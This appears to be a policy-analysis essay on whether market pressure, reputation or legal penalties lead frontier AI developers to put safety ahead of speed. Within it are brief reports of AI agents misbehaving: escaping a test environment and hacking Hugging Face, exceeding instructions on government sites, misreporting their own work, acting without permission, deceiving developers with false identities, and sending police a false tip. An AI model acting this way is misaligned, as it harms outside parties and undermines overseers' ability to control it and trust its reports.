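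As an exception, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when the framework appeared.

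Because of its conditions, the clause doesn't simply let a company copy the least careful one, but the third condition may not restrain much. Suppose three companies each have a model that can find security holes in hospital software. Criminals who can already use the first model gain less from the second and still less from the third, so the second and third companies can each truthfully say that their own release adds little risk. If those two companies would otherwise have held back, the first careless release has led to two more. Anthropic's new policy permits a similar argument from "marginal risk", although the company's board and trust must approve a decision that relies heavily on it.

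The clause describes only what OpenAI might do. OpenAI did not invoke it when announcing a slowdown in August 2026, at a time when a model called Astra seemed likely to reach the Critical threshold. Still, both companies have put in writing that their standards may depend on their competitors', which is hard to reconcile with the view that conscience or customers will hold each developer to a fixed standard.

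### Hurried tests and late reports

The evidence about actual testing is weaker. The Decoder noted that OpenAI released its new framework shortly after reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The main report, published by the Financial Times in April 2025, relied on people who had tested the models. They said they had days to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4, and one recalled that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

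Both accounts may be accurate. Automated tests can cover in a day what once took people weeks, and a company that does the same safety work faster has not given up any safety. But automation works best for dangers somebody has already thought to test for. Faster versions of the old tests would miss the kind of fault that testers discover after two months of trying things out.

The most specific accusation concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that the company moved the launch forward to beat a Google event by one day, and cut months of planned safety testing to one week. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. The Washington Post, citing employees, had reported in July 2024 that the company compressed the tests into a week. A spokeswoman told the newspaper that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our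 safety process", but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for staff.

The lawsuit and the newspaper story agree, but they may rely on the same sources, so they don't count as two independent confirmations. The compressed tests that the Post described were for catastrophic dangers such as weapons, whereas the lawsuit is about how a chatbot talked to a vulnerable teenager over several months. A longer version of the same tests might not have found that problem. If the allegation is true, it is a problem for advocates of liability as well as for OpenAI, because the company would have hurried even though American law already allowed injured people to sue it.

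Late or missing safety reports are easier to verify because anyone can compare the dates. These reports, called system cards or model cards, describe a model's risks and tests. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-4o in August 2024, nearly three months after the launch. Google gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August.

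A late report does not prove that the tests were late, since a company may have finished its checks and put off writing them up. But outsiders cannot object to a release over results they have not seen, and customers cannot choose the safer product. Late reporting is not universal. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, 2026, the day the model came out. By then California required large developers to publish such reports, so the contrast with 2024 and 2025 could reflect the law, although OpenAI had published many of its earlier cards on time without a legal requirement.

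### Scoring the promises

Individual cases can be cherry-picked, so to reduce this risk two projects have scored many companies on the same criteria. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release, protect their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and report on risks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them.

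OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average across the sixteen companies was only a little over half. They did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies more on judgement. For the December 2025 edition, the institute collected public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, sorted them under 35 indicators, and asked eight outside experts to grade eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people. The institute's campaigning is a reason to treat its choice of indicators with some care, though the outside experts assigned the grades.

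Both exercises mainly measure what companies disclose. A company that scored zero for weight security might guard its weights badly, or it might guard them well and sensibly keep its methods secret from thieves. Scores can also be too high. OpenAI came first in the White House study in the same year that its testers complained to the Financial Times about having only days for testing. A rubric that awards a point for publishing test results does not measure whether the testers had enough time.

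Developers' scores differ widely even though they face much the same law, so something besides the threat of penalties must influence them, such as their size, their customers or the views of the people in charge. The scores also give a rough idea of how well companies keep promises that carry no specific penalty. The figure of a little over half probably overstates their willingness to take burdensome steps, since companies tend to promise what they already do or expect to find easy. Nobody has a matching score for promises backed by fines, so the figure does not show how much fines would add.

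### Models that companies held back

The evidence on the other side is mostly from 2026, but there is one well-known earlier case. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse, and published it about nine months later. The company did not face a fine under any AI law. It also had no product to sell, so it lost little by waiting, and publicity about a model too dangerous to release may have benefited it more than the model itself.

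Anthropic gave up more when it held back Claude Mythos Preview, its first Mythos-class model. Kobie (2026) writes in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that Anthropic offered access only to approved organisations, out of concern that the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that defenders needed time to repair them first. Most of the harm from a general release would have fallen on people with no connection to Anthropic whose computers criminals attacked. According to the economic argument, these are the cases in which companies take too little care.

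Motives other than safety and marketing could also have contributed. Companies that wanted the model for defence could still buy access, so Anthropic lost only part of its sales. Serving a large new model to everyone also takes scarce chips. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the model's abilities prompted regulatory scrutiny and that the Pentagon had banned it. A company already at odds with the government had reason to avoid being blamed for a wave of hacking. None of these factors explains the decision so well that concern for safety can be left out.

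OpenAI's slowdown in August came after its AI agents broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and after OpenAI determined on August 7 that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, confirms that the company paused only some of its training. For two weeks, it halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued.

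OpenAI used the pause to isolate its test environments from the internet and extend its monitoring. It estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, and that experts put the computing cost of investigating the hack at $4 million to $15 million. The total cost, including lost time, is unknown.

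OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its announcement lists the incident as one of two reasons for urgency. After such a failure, even a company that cared only about protecting itself would want to repair its test environments, because another break-in could bring lawsuits and investigations. OpenAI has also faced allegations that it broke California's AI safety law. Another explanation is that the framework required safeguards during development at the Critical threshold. OpenAI acted on that rule at some expense, although no statute contained it. Voluntary commitments can therefore affect conduct, at least when the whole industry is watching.

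The delay to the product itself was short. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called it possibly the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over hacking risks, but OpenAI had already made clear that it would eventually release the model. It began the release on September 3, less than four weeks after the August 7 finding. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited group of organisations got the model first, paying ChatGPT customers were to get it within days, and only a small set of trusted testers had access to its strongest hacking abilities.

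OpenAI paused training again on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, and the agents' actions had just embarrassed OpenAI in front of the US government. But President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so the company had little reason to expect the White House to order a halt soon.

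### The cancelled model

Three days later, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, calls this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

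OpenAI confirmed on the record its decision to scrap Astra 6.1, which had real drawbacks for the company. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) points out that the announcement came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson also considers the suspicion that OpenAI was trying to impress investors with how powerful its technology was, and notes that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

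Product quality is a more plausible alternative. An assistant that lies about whether it has done a job, or does things with a customer's files and accounts without permission, is a worse product for that customer. Jain describes the decision as a balance between two things customers want, which are that the model stay within its instructions and that it avoid "laziness" when a task gets difficult. A developer guided purely by sales might well have made the same choice, as the one-company model predicts for safety work that pays for itself.

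Legal risk also gives developers a reason to be cautious. When an agent exceeds its authority and damages somebody's system, the injured party has a definite loss and an obvious company to sue. OpenAI had just dealt with several such incidents, and releasing a model that its own tests had shown to be less obedient would have been hard to defend in court. So the threat of damages may already have had some of the effect that advocates of sanctions want.

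OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 because it fell short of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but went on selling Astra, which had serious faults of a similar kind. Jackson reports that on the day of the cancellation, the UK government's AI Security Institute published tests in which Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. For example, it invented false identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

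The cancellation also did not delay OpenAI for long. The company kept the underlying model as the basis for later versions. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that the successor came out on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation and perhaps a month after GPT-6.1 would have appeared. If OpenAI fixed the faults in that time, this is what putting safety first should look like, and a longer delay would have been pointless. But we can infer little from it about what the company would do if the repair took a year and a competitor was about to overtake it.

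Moonshot, a Chinese developer, reduced its model's hacking ability instead of delaying its release. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test dropped from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model far better at hacking than the previous one.

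Removing the material made sense for a model that anyone can download, because users can strip out filters that a company adds afterwards. It may also have reassured foreign businesses and officials on both sides of the Pacific. As with Mythos, though, most of the benefit goes to people who aren't Moonshot's customers, and some customers would have liked the stronger model for testing their own defences. The case also shows that willingness to make sacrifices for safety isn't limited to a few American companies with a reputation for caution.

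### What the record supports

The claim that no developer would put safety ahead of speed without penalties looks very weak. Three companies have accepted some commercial loss to reduce a danger, and in two of those cases strangers would have borne most of the harm. The threat of lawsuits may explain these decisions, but that leaves open why the same threat did not prevent the hurried tests and missing reports of 2024 and 2025.

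The record better supports the more moderate claim that some developers will be careful without fines, but too few of them will be, or they won't be careful enough. The delays mostly lasted weeks. Anthropic has withdrawn its general promise to pause, and OpenAI's promise allows for adjustment if a rival is careless. The companies that held models back are also among the better performers in the Safety Index, so their conduct is weak evidence of how the companies with Ds will behave. Jackson worries in particular about Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, which trail the leaders and could gain most from ignoring a problem that made a competitor stop. How far short the industry falls is uncertain, because a delay of a few weeks may be more than enough to deal with one fault and far too short for another.

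There is much less evidence on whether fines are the only remedy. The main obstacle Anthropic describes is that it cannot bind its competitors. A fine that applied to every developer might remove that obstacle, but so might a regulator with the power to stop releases. In its policy, Anthropic prefers a version of the second option, in which outside bodies decide whether each frontier developer's case for safety is good enough.

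## Do customers, investors and reputation already punish unsafe releases?

A careless developer can lose customers, staff and investors even if no court or regulator makes it pay anything. If it expects those losses to be large enough, fines add little incentive to be careful. David Sacks made roughly this argument when he cited market pressure as a reason to do without an approval regime. Research on other industries supports the argument when a company harms its own customers, but much less when it harms strangers.

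### Why sellers keep their promises

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a company would deliver the quality it had promised if no court would enforce the promise. In their model, managers care only about money, and buyers cannot judge quality until they have paid. But if the company cheats one buyer, all buyers know by their next purchase, and they never again trust it with anything whose quality they cannot check before paying.

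Suppose the company earns H a year by keeping its promise. It could instead earn a larger sum, C, for one year by charging the same price for something cheaper to make, after which its customers leave. At an interest rate of r, the honest profits are worth H/r today and the year of cheating is worth C/(1 + r). The company therefore keeps its promise if

C/H < (1 + r)/r

At 10% interest, the right-hand side is 11, so a developer that earns $1 billion a year from properly tested models would stay honest unless it could make more than $11 billion in a single year by passing off untested models as tested.

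The threat works only if honest business is profitable. Under perfect competition, prices fall until they just cover costs, so an honest company has no profit to lose and any gain from cheating will tempt it. Suppose the developer could make $3 billion in a year by cheating, which is not enough to make it worthwhile. A price war then cuts its yearly profit from $1 billion to $100 million if it is honest, and from $3 billion to $2.1 billion if it cheats. Cheating is now worthwhile, because it only has to bring in more than $1.1 billion.

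Klein and Leffler concluded that buyers must pay a premium if they want to rely on a seller's promises. A company also has more to lose if it has spent heavily on things that would be worthless outside the business, such as advertising its name. A disgraced AI developer could still rent out its chips, but its brand would be worth little.

The leading developers have a lot to lose from a scandal. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. Most of that value depends on profits expected from future sales. A scandal that cut that valuation by 5% would cost shareholders almost $90 billion, many times the $5 billion that Facebook paid over Cambridge Analytica. Customers can also leave quickly, since several companies sell similar models. If this is roughly right, developers already risk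 market losses larger than the fines most legislatures would be willing to set.

### What buyers would have to know

The calculation assumes that every customer finds out about the cheating within a year. Suppose instead that they have only a chance q of finding out in any given year. A company that escapes notice can cheat again the next year, so cheating is worth C/(r + q) today, and the company stays honest if

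C − H < q·H/r

The left-hand side is the extra profit from a year of cheating. The right-hand side is the chance of exposure multiplied by the value of the honest business, which is an expected penalty imposed by customers instead of a court. The calculation below is for the developer that earns $1 billion a year honestly, with interest at 10%.

| Chance that customers find out in a year | Extra yearly profit at which cheating pays |
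|---|---|
| 100% | $10 billion |
| 10% | $1 billion |
| 1% | $100 million |

A developer that skimps on making its chatbot accurate is near the top of this table, because users catch invented facts within days. Skimping on tests of whether the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon is near the bottom, since it could go on for years without any customer noticing. The amounts also shrink if the company cares mainly about the next few years. A developer that expects the AI race to end soon may discount later profits at a rate of 50%, which would cut every figure in the right-hand column to a fifth of its value.

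In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, argue that market forces, liability and regulation all push AI companies toward safety, but more weakly than in other industries. In their account, markets produce safe products when companies and buyers both know how safe a product is, when buyers prefer safer products and act on that preference, and when the company expects to deal with the same people for a long time. Where these conditions fail, liability and regulation can compensate.

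| Source of pressure | When it works | Why it may fall short for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Market forces | Buyers can compare safety, and unsafe products hurt them | Buyers cannot inspect a neural network, and much of the harm falls on other people |
| Liability | Courts can trace the harm to a company that can pay for it | The harm may be spread thinly across society, or be too large for any company or insurer |
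| Regulation | Officials understand the technology and act in time | Officials find the risks hard to measure, and companies can move abroad |

Buyers can't evaluate the safety of AI, just as passengers can't evaluate aviation software. They could wait to see which products fail, but they would be exposed in the meantime, and waiting doesn't help if the first failure is a catastrophe. A developer may not know how safe its model is either. If it wrongly believes the model is safe, reputation gives no extra protection, because the developer doesn't think it has anything to hide.

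AI products often put someone other than the buyer at risk. Courts use software to predict whether defendants will reoffend, and a biased prediction hurts the defendant, who had no say in choosing the product. Askell and colleagues also cite Microsoft, which called for regulation of facial recognition. A company might prefer to sell a version that nobody can misuse, but without liability or regulation, the safeguards may cost more than they bring in.

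Market discipline would be weakest if AI improved in a sudden leap. A company years ahead of everyone else could profit enormously before customers had time to react, and might no longer need their approval. But Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first may be worth little, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If the advantage of entering later is large, a careful developer gives up less by waiting.

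They also ask why drug companies, which profit from getting to market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and the market have together made those companies bear more of the cost of their failures. This supports the view that unsafe conduct has to be expensive. But the argument doesn't show which of the four had the most effect, so it cannot establish that the market would be too weak without fines.

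Askell and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this. Employees who object to a dangerous product can resign or make trouble, which can restrain a company even when customers are indifferent.

### Fraud and pollution compared

Economists estimate reputational penalties from share prices. They compare a company's share price on the day newspapers first report its misconduct with the price predicted from the rest of the market's movements. The difference, multiplied by the number of shares, is what investors think the news will cost the company. Economists then subtract fines, damages and other legal costs to estimate the reputational penalty.

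Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott used this method in a 1993 study of 132 cases of alleged or actual corporate fraud between 1978 and 1987. According to a University of Washington news release, the companies' shares lost an average of $60.8 million in value, and legal costs accounted for only 5.5% of the loss. Karpoff and Lott attributed the rest to lost sales and higher costs. Karpoff concluded that market discipline is the main thing keeping companies honest and that large, arbitrary increases in criminal penalties can do more harm than good.

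One objection is that when a company is found to have lied about its profits, part of the fall in its share price corrects investors' earlier overestimate of those profits and has nothing to do with customers leaving. A later study, Karpoff, Lee and Martin's *The cost to firms of cooking the books*, therefore defines the reputational penalty more narrowly, as the value of lost sales and of higher contracting and financing costs. It examined all 585 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pursued for misleading accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the reputational penalty was more than 7.5 times the total of all legal penalties.

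For pollution, by contrast, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost share value about equal to their legal penalties. They concluded that the law, rather than the market, is mainly what disciplines polluters. According to the asset manager Mirova's summary of the same title, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. A first report of an allegation lowered the company's share value by an average of 1.69% over two days, and a first report of formal charges lowered it by 1.58%.

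Karpoff and his co-authors had data on penalties for 148 of the cases. The average fine or damage award was $13.2 million, and the average cost of cleaning up or complying with the law was $93.6 million. These legal costs came to 2.26% of the companies' market value, but the average share loss was only 0.62%, so none of the loss could be attributed to reputation. When the researchers excluded cases that the press first reported at settlement, about a fifth of the share loss appeared to be reputational, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. Share losses were larger where the eventual fine or damage award was larger, and did not depend on the type of harm.

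*Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999), an earlier paper on a smaller sample, explains the contrast with an example. If an electroplating company dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer, fishermen downstream lose their catch. They were never the company's customers, so they cannot punish it by buying elsewhere. Its customers still get the same metal parts and have no direct reason to leave. A company that defrauds its customers, however, hurts the people whose business it needs.

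Harm to strangers can still affect a company's sales. Customers may take falsified pollution records as a sign that the company's products are unsafe too, or boycott the company out of concern for the environment. A waste company with a bad record may struggle to find a town that will accept a new incinerator. The 2005 results imply that such effects were small on average, but the data end in 2000, before social media could spread bad news quickly. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with newer data and found smaller share losses and, again, no significant reputational penalty.

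Companies seem to understand that consumers' opinions matter to them. In *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues classified 21,932 press releases from before and after serious violations such as oil spills. After a violation was exposed, companies did more to rebuild their reputations. Whatever the violation, these efforts were aimed at consumers and usually did nothing for the people it had harmed.

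Under the standard economic theory of penalties, the total a company expects to lose, through the law and the market together, should equal the harm it does. The law has to add relatively little if customers will leave anyway, but nearly the whole penalty if they won't. An AI model that deletes a client's files harms a customer who can leave, as in the fraud cases. Most catastrophic risks from AI are more like the polluted river because the victims aren't customers, as when a model helps criminals attack a hospital that never bought it.

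Some harms to outsiders also concern customers. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the immediate victim was another company, but every business that had given OpenAI's agents access to its own systems learned something about what they might do there and had a selfish reason to care. The comparison with pollution may also fail for the worst disasters. The environmental studies cover cases where fines and damage awards averaged $13.2 million. Customers who overlook a chemical spill might well refuse to deal with a company whose product had killed thousands of people.

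### Signs from the AI market

An event study of AI safety failures would show directly whether investors punish them. Researchers have applied the method to other AI news. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses it to compare companies whose shares tend to move with AI use against those whose shares don't, in the days around major model releases. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) covers news about what AI agents can do. It reports that after one such event in February 2026, share prices fell most sharply among service companies whose revenue the technology threatened. Investors evidently follow AI news closely and distinguish between businesses, but in both cases they were reacting to capabilities rather than safety failures.

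Safety incidents are harder to study through share prices. Anthropic had no public share price until November 2026. Google has had one for decades, but so much of its revenue comes from advertising that even a serious problem with one AI model might not visibly move its share price.

Disclosing risks to investors, as Anthropic did in its share offering, might seem like a substitute for financial sanctions. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk as it prepares* (2026) reports that about 90 of the roughly 300 pages in the company's prospectus for investors were about risks, including damage to its reputation. Anthropic warned that its safeguards were incomplete and that people had already got around them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, ranks the warnings among the most extreme that any company has made when going public. The warnings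 weren't purely hypothetical, since ABC News had also reported that Anthropic's models hacked three organisations on their own during tests and that one sent Philadelphia police a false tip in a murder investigation.

Investors bought about $81 billion of shares anyway, in the largest such offering on record, so the incidents clearly did not cut Anthropic off from capital. They may still have cost it a lot of money. Investors might have paid $90 a share instead of the $83 offer price if the company had a clean record, but there was no share price from before the incidents to compare. Fortune reported that the shares dropped below $83 within a week and stood about 45% above it by December 4, during a volatile period for AI companies in general. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, so even a 1% discount for unsafe conduct would amount to $15 billion, but nobody could detect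 it among price swings that large.

The offering is equally poor evidence that investors reward safety. Although an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety central to Anthropic's brand, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. A developer with the same customers and a worse safety record might have done just as well.

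OpenAI's revenue is also ambiguous evidence. At the end of November 2026 it was about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarised. OpenAI, however, says it is growing rapidly. Some customers may have left because they lost trust in the company after its agents' misconduct since July. But OpenAI had also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over safety, and released no new flagship model from early September to mid-November. The flat revenue could therefore be a penalty for unsafe conduct, a penalty for caution, or the result of competitors offering better products.

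Even the trend is uncertain, because a widely reported September figure of $70 billion included partners' sales in full, as Axios explained in October. To measure the penalty for unsafe releases, researchers would need to know which customers left and why, or find two developers with similar products and customers where only one developer had a serious incident.

The developers' own accounts of what customers want are more informative. Daniela Amodei mentioned predictability and Saachi Jain mentioned obedience, both of which concern the customer's own work. The danger from Anthropic's Mythos model was to outsiders, and by Amodei's account customers were eager to use it while Anthropic was holding it back. She had reason to make the model sound desirable, but her remark fits the pollution studies well.

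The Morningstar analyst regards misbehaving agents as an investment risk that grows as the agents get more autonomy and access to real systems. A failure could bring legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower adoption or a loss of trust among business customers. The first two of these come from the law. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, went bankrupt in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of young users, and its collapse also has both legal and commercial elements. An investor who sells shares after an incident may be predicting court decisions as much as customers' reactions, which is why Karpoff and his colleagues had to subtract legal costs before estimating reputational losses.

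### How lawsuits inform the market

Subtracting legal costs still understates what the law contributes, because courts also produce much of the information that customers and investors act on. In *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, Jacob and Shapira (2022) describe four stages by which bad news damages a company's reputation. Someone has to reveal the facts, the news has to reach enough people, those people have to believe the source, and they have to blame a lasting fault in the company. The last stage is necessary because a one-off accident is a poor guide to what the company will do next.

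Jacob and Shapira describe a study of airline crashes by Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney. It found that an airline's shares fell significantly when the Wall Street Journal attributed a crash to something inside the airline, such as poor maintenance. Shares did not fall significantly when the newspaper blamed the weather or airport staff, because passengers then had no reason to avoid the airline.

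Lawsuits can help at all four stages. Lawyers can demand internal emails and question executives under oath, which customers and most journalists cannot do. Reporters get detailed documents they can quote without fear of a libel suit, so the news reaches more people. Readers trust court records more than rumours. A judge's opinion often explains whether the company knew about the danger and could have prevented it.

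This last kind of information depends on the rule the court applies. Under negligence, the court examines what the company knew, what it could have done and how its precautions compared with those of others in the industry, whereas under strict liability it examines only whether the company's activity caused the harm. Jacob and Shapira use this difference to explain why doctors' organisations in several countries lobbied for strict liability in the 1990s, even though it would have made it easier for patients to win. Insurance covers the damages, but it cannot repair a doctor's reputation after a court has found them careless. American hospitals can check a national database of malpractice findings before they hire someone.

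By the same argument, a lawsuit against an AI developer, such as *Raine v. OpenAI*, has value beyond any damages. The parents' claim that OpenAI rushed its safety tests is only an allegation, and customers can reasonably ignore it or believe the company's denial. Internal schedules and sworn testimony could show whether it is true. A court looking into negligence would also want to know how long other developers spent on similar tests, which would help customers choose between them. If OpenAI had to pay whether or not it had been negligent, the court might never need to examine how long anyone spent on testing.

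The fraud studies are therefore weak evidence of how well reputation works where nobody has the power to investigate. The SEC had taken enforcement action against all 585 companies in the study by Karpoff, Lee and Martin. Customers and lenders imposed a penalty several times larger than the legal one, but in cases where a government agency had investigated and published its findings. Anthropic's prospectus is a smaller example of how reputation can depend on law, since companies disclose frightening facts to investors partly because American law lets shareholders sue over serious omissions. Legal and reputational penalties can therefore reinforce each other, and a modest fine may be more effective than it looks if the case behind it exposes how a company tested its models.

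Buyers can also learn about unsafe models without fines or damages. Fortune reported that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, and Britain's AI Security Institute publishes tests of models built by others. A law could require such testing and publication for every frontier model, as some regulators publish the results of workplace inspections. Lawsuits, by contrast, often end in secret settlements.

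Good information also achieves little if customers have no safer alternative. Jacob and Shapira point out that reputation has little effect when every seller is accused of the same misconduct. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which their agents hacked other organisations, so a customer who switched from one to the other could not be confident of getting a safer product.

Rare disasters are the hardest case for market pressure, because they produce no court records or unhappy customers until they happen. Suppose careful testing keeps the chance of a disaster at 0.1% a year and skipping the tests raises it to 2%. The careful developer has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, and the careless one still has an 82% chance. If neither has a disaster, customers will see the same safety record for both.

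## What penalties can AI developers face today, and are they large enough to matter?

Customers can't punish carelessness they never see, so punishing it is left to the law. As of December 2026, the European Union and three American states have passed laws that set financial penalties for frontier developers that break safety rules. The maximum penalties range from $1 million per violation to 3% of a company's worldwide sales. The American laws mostly punish developers for failing to publish or report something, not for an unsafe release. No regulator appears to have fined a developer under any of these laws. The most important case so far, which California brought against OpenAI in November, relies on much older laws.

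### What each law punishes

| Law | In force | What brings a penalty | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with fines since August 2, 2026 | Failing to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure a model or cooperate with regulators | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Failing to publish safety documents or report incidents, misleading the public, or breaking one's own safety framework | $1 million per violation |
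| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027 | Much the same, plus failing to get a yearly outside audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Schatz–Warner bill (US Congress) | No, only proposed | Breaking standards set by a new federal AI Safety Board | $250,000 per violation per day |

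The AI Act comes closest to punishing unsafe development itself, because developers of the most powerful models must reduce the risks they find as well as report them. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can demand documents, examine a model directly and require changes, which in extreme cases include taking the model off the market (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), companies generally have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

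Article 101, the Act's provision on fines for general-purpose models, sets the same 3% cap for refusing to hand over information or open a model to inspection as for other breaches. Christoph gives a lower cap for these refusals, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but those figures resemble the ones in Article 99 for giving misleading information to national authorities. If the cap for refusals were lower, a company with a serious breach to hide could save money by refusing to cooperate. Article 101 also requires the Commission to find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, so an accident that reasonable care could not have prevented should not lead to a fine.

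The penalties in California's SB 53 apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with every new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and its size depends on how severe the violation was.

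SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. If a developer's tests showed that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer could publish that result and release the model without penalty, as long as its framework allowed the release. It could also rewrite the framework, since the law only requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Unlike the White House commitments, though, the law makes a developer's own safety promises enforceable until the developer changes them.

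California and New York weakened the first two state laws before they were final. Late changes to California's SB 53 included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis for the state legislature. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The version Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to dropped the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, although it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

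Illinois will require large developers to undergo an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. Their support suggests that neither company sees penalties of a few million dollars as a serious threat, though they may also have wanted the states' rules to match.

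Congress has passed nothing comparable. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced their bill on September 24, 2026, and that the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote by early October. An older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit their most advanced systems for federal testing. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists the penalty for noncompliance as at least $1 million a day. Both bills expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, though their sponsors could reintroduce them.

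A federal law could also remove penalties, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Mills describes a separate House draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Developers planning beyond the next year or two can't be sure which of today's penalties will still exist.

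### Enforcement so far

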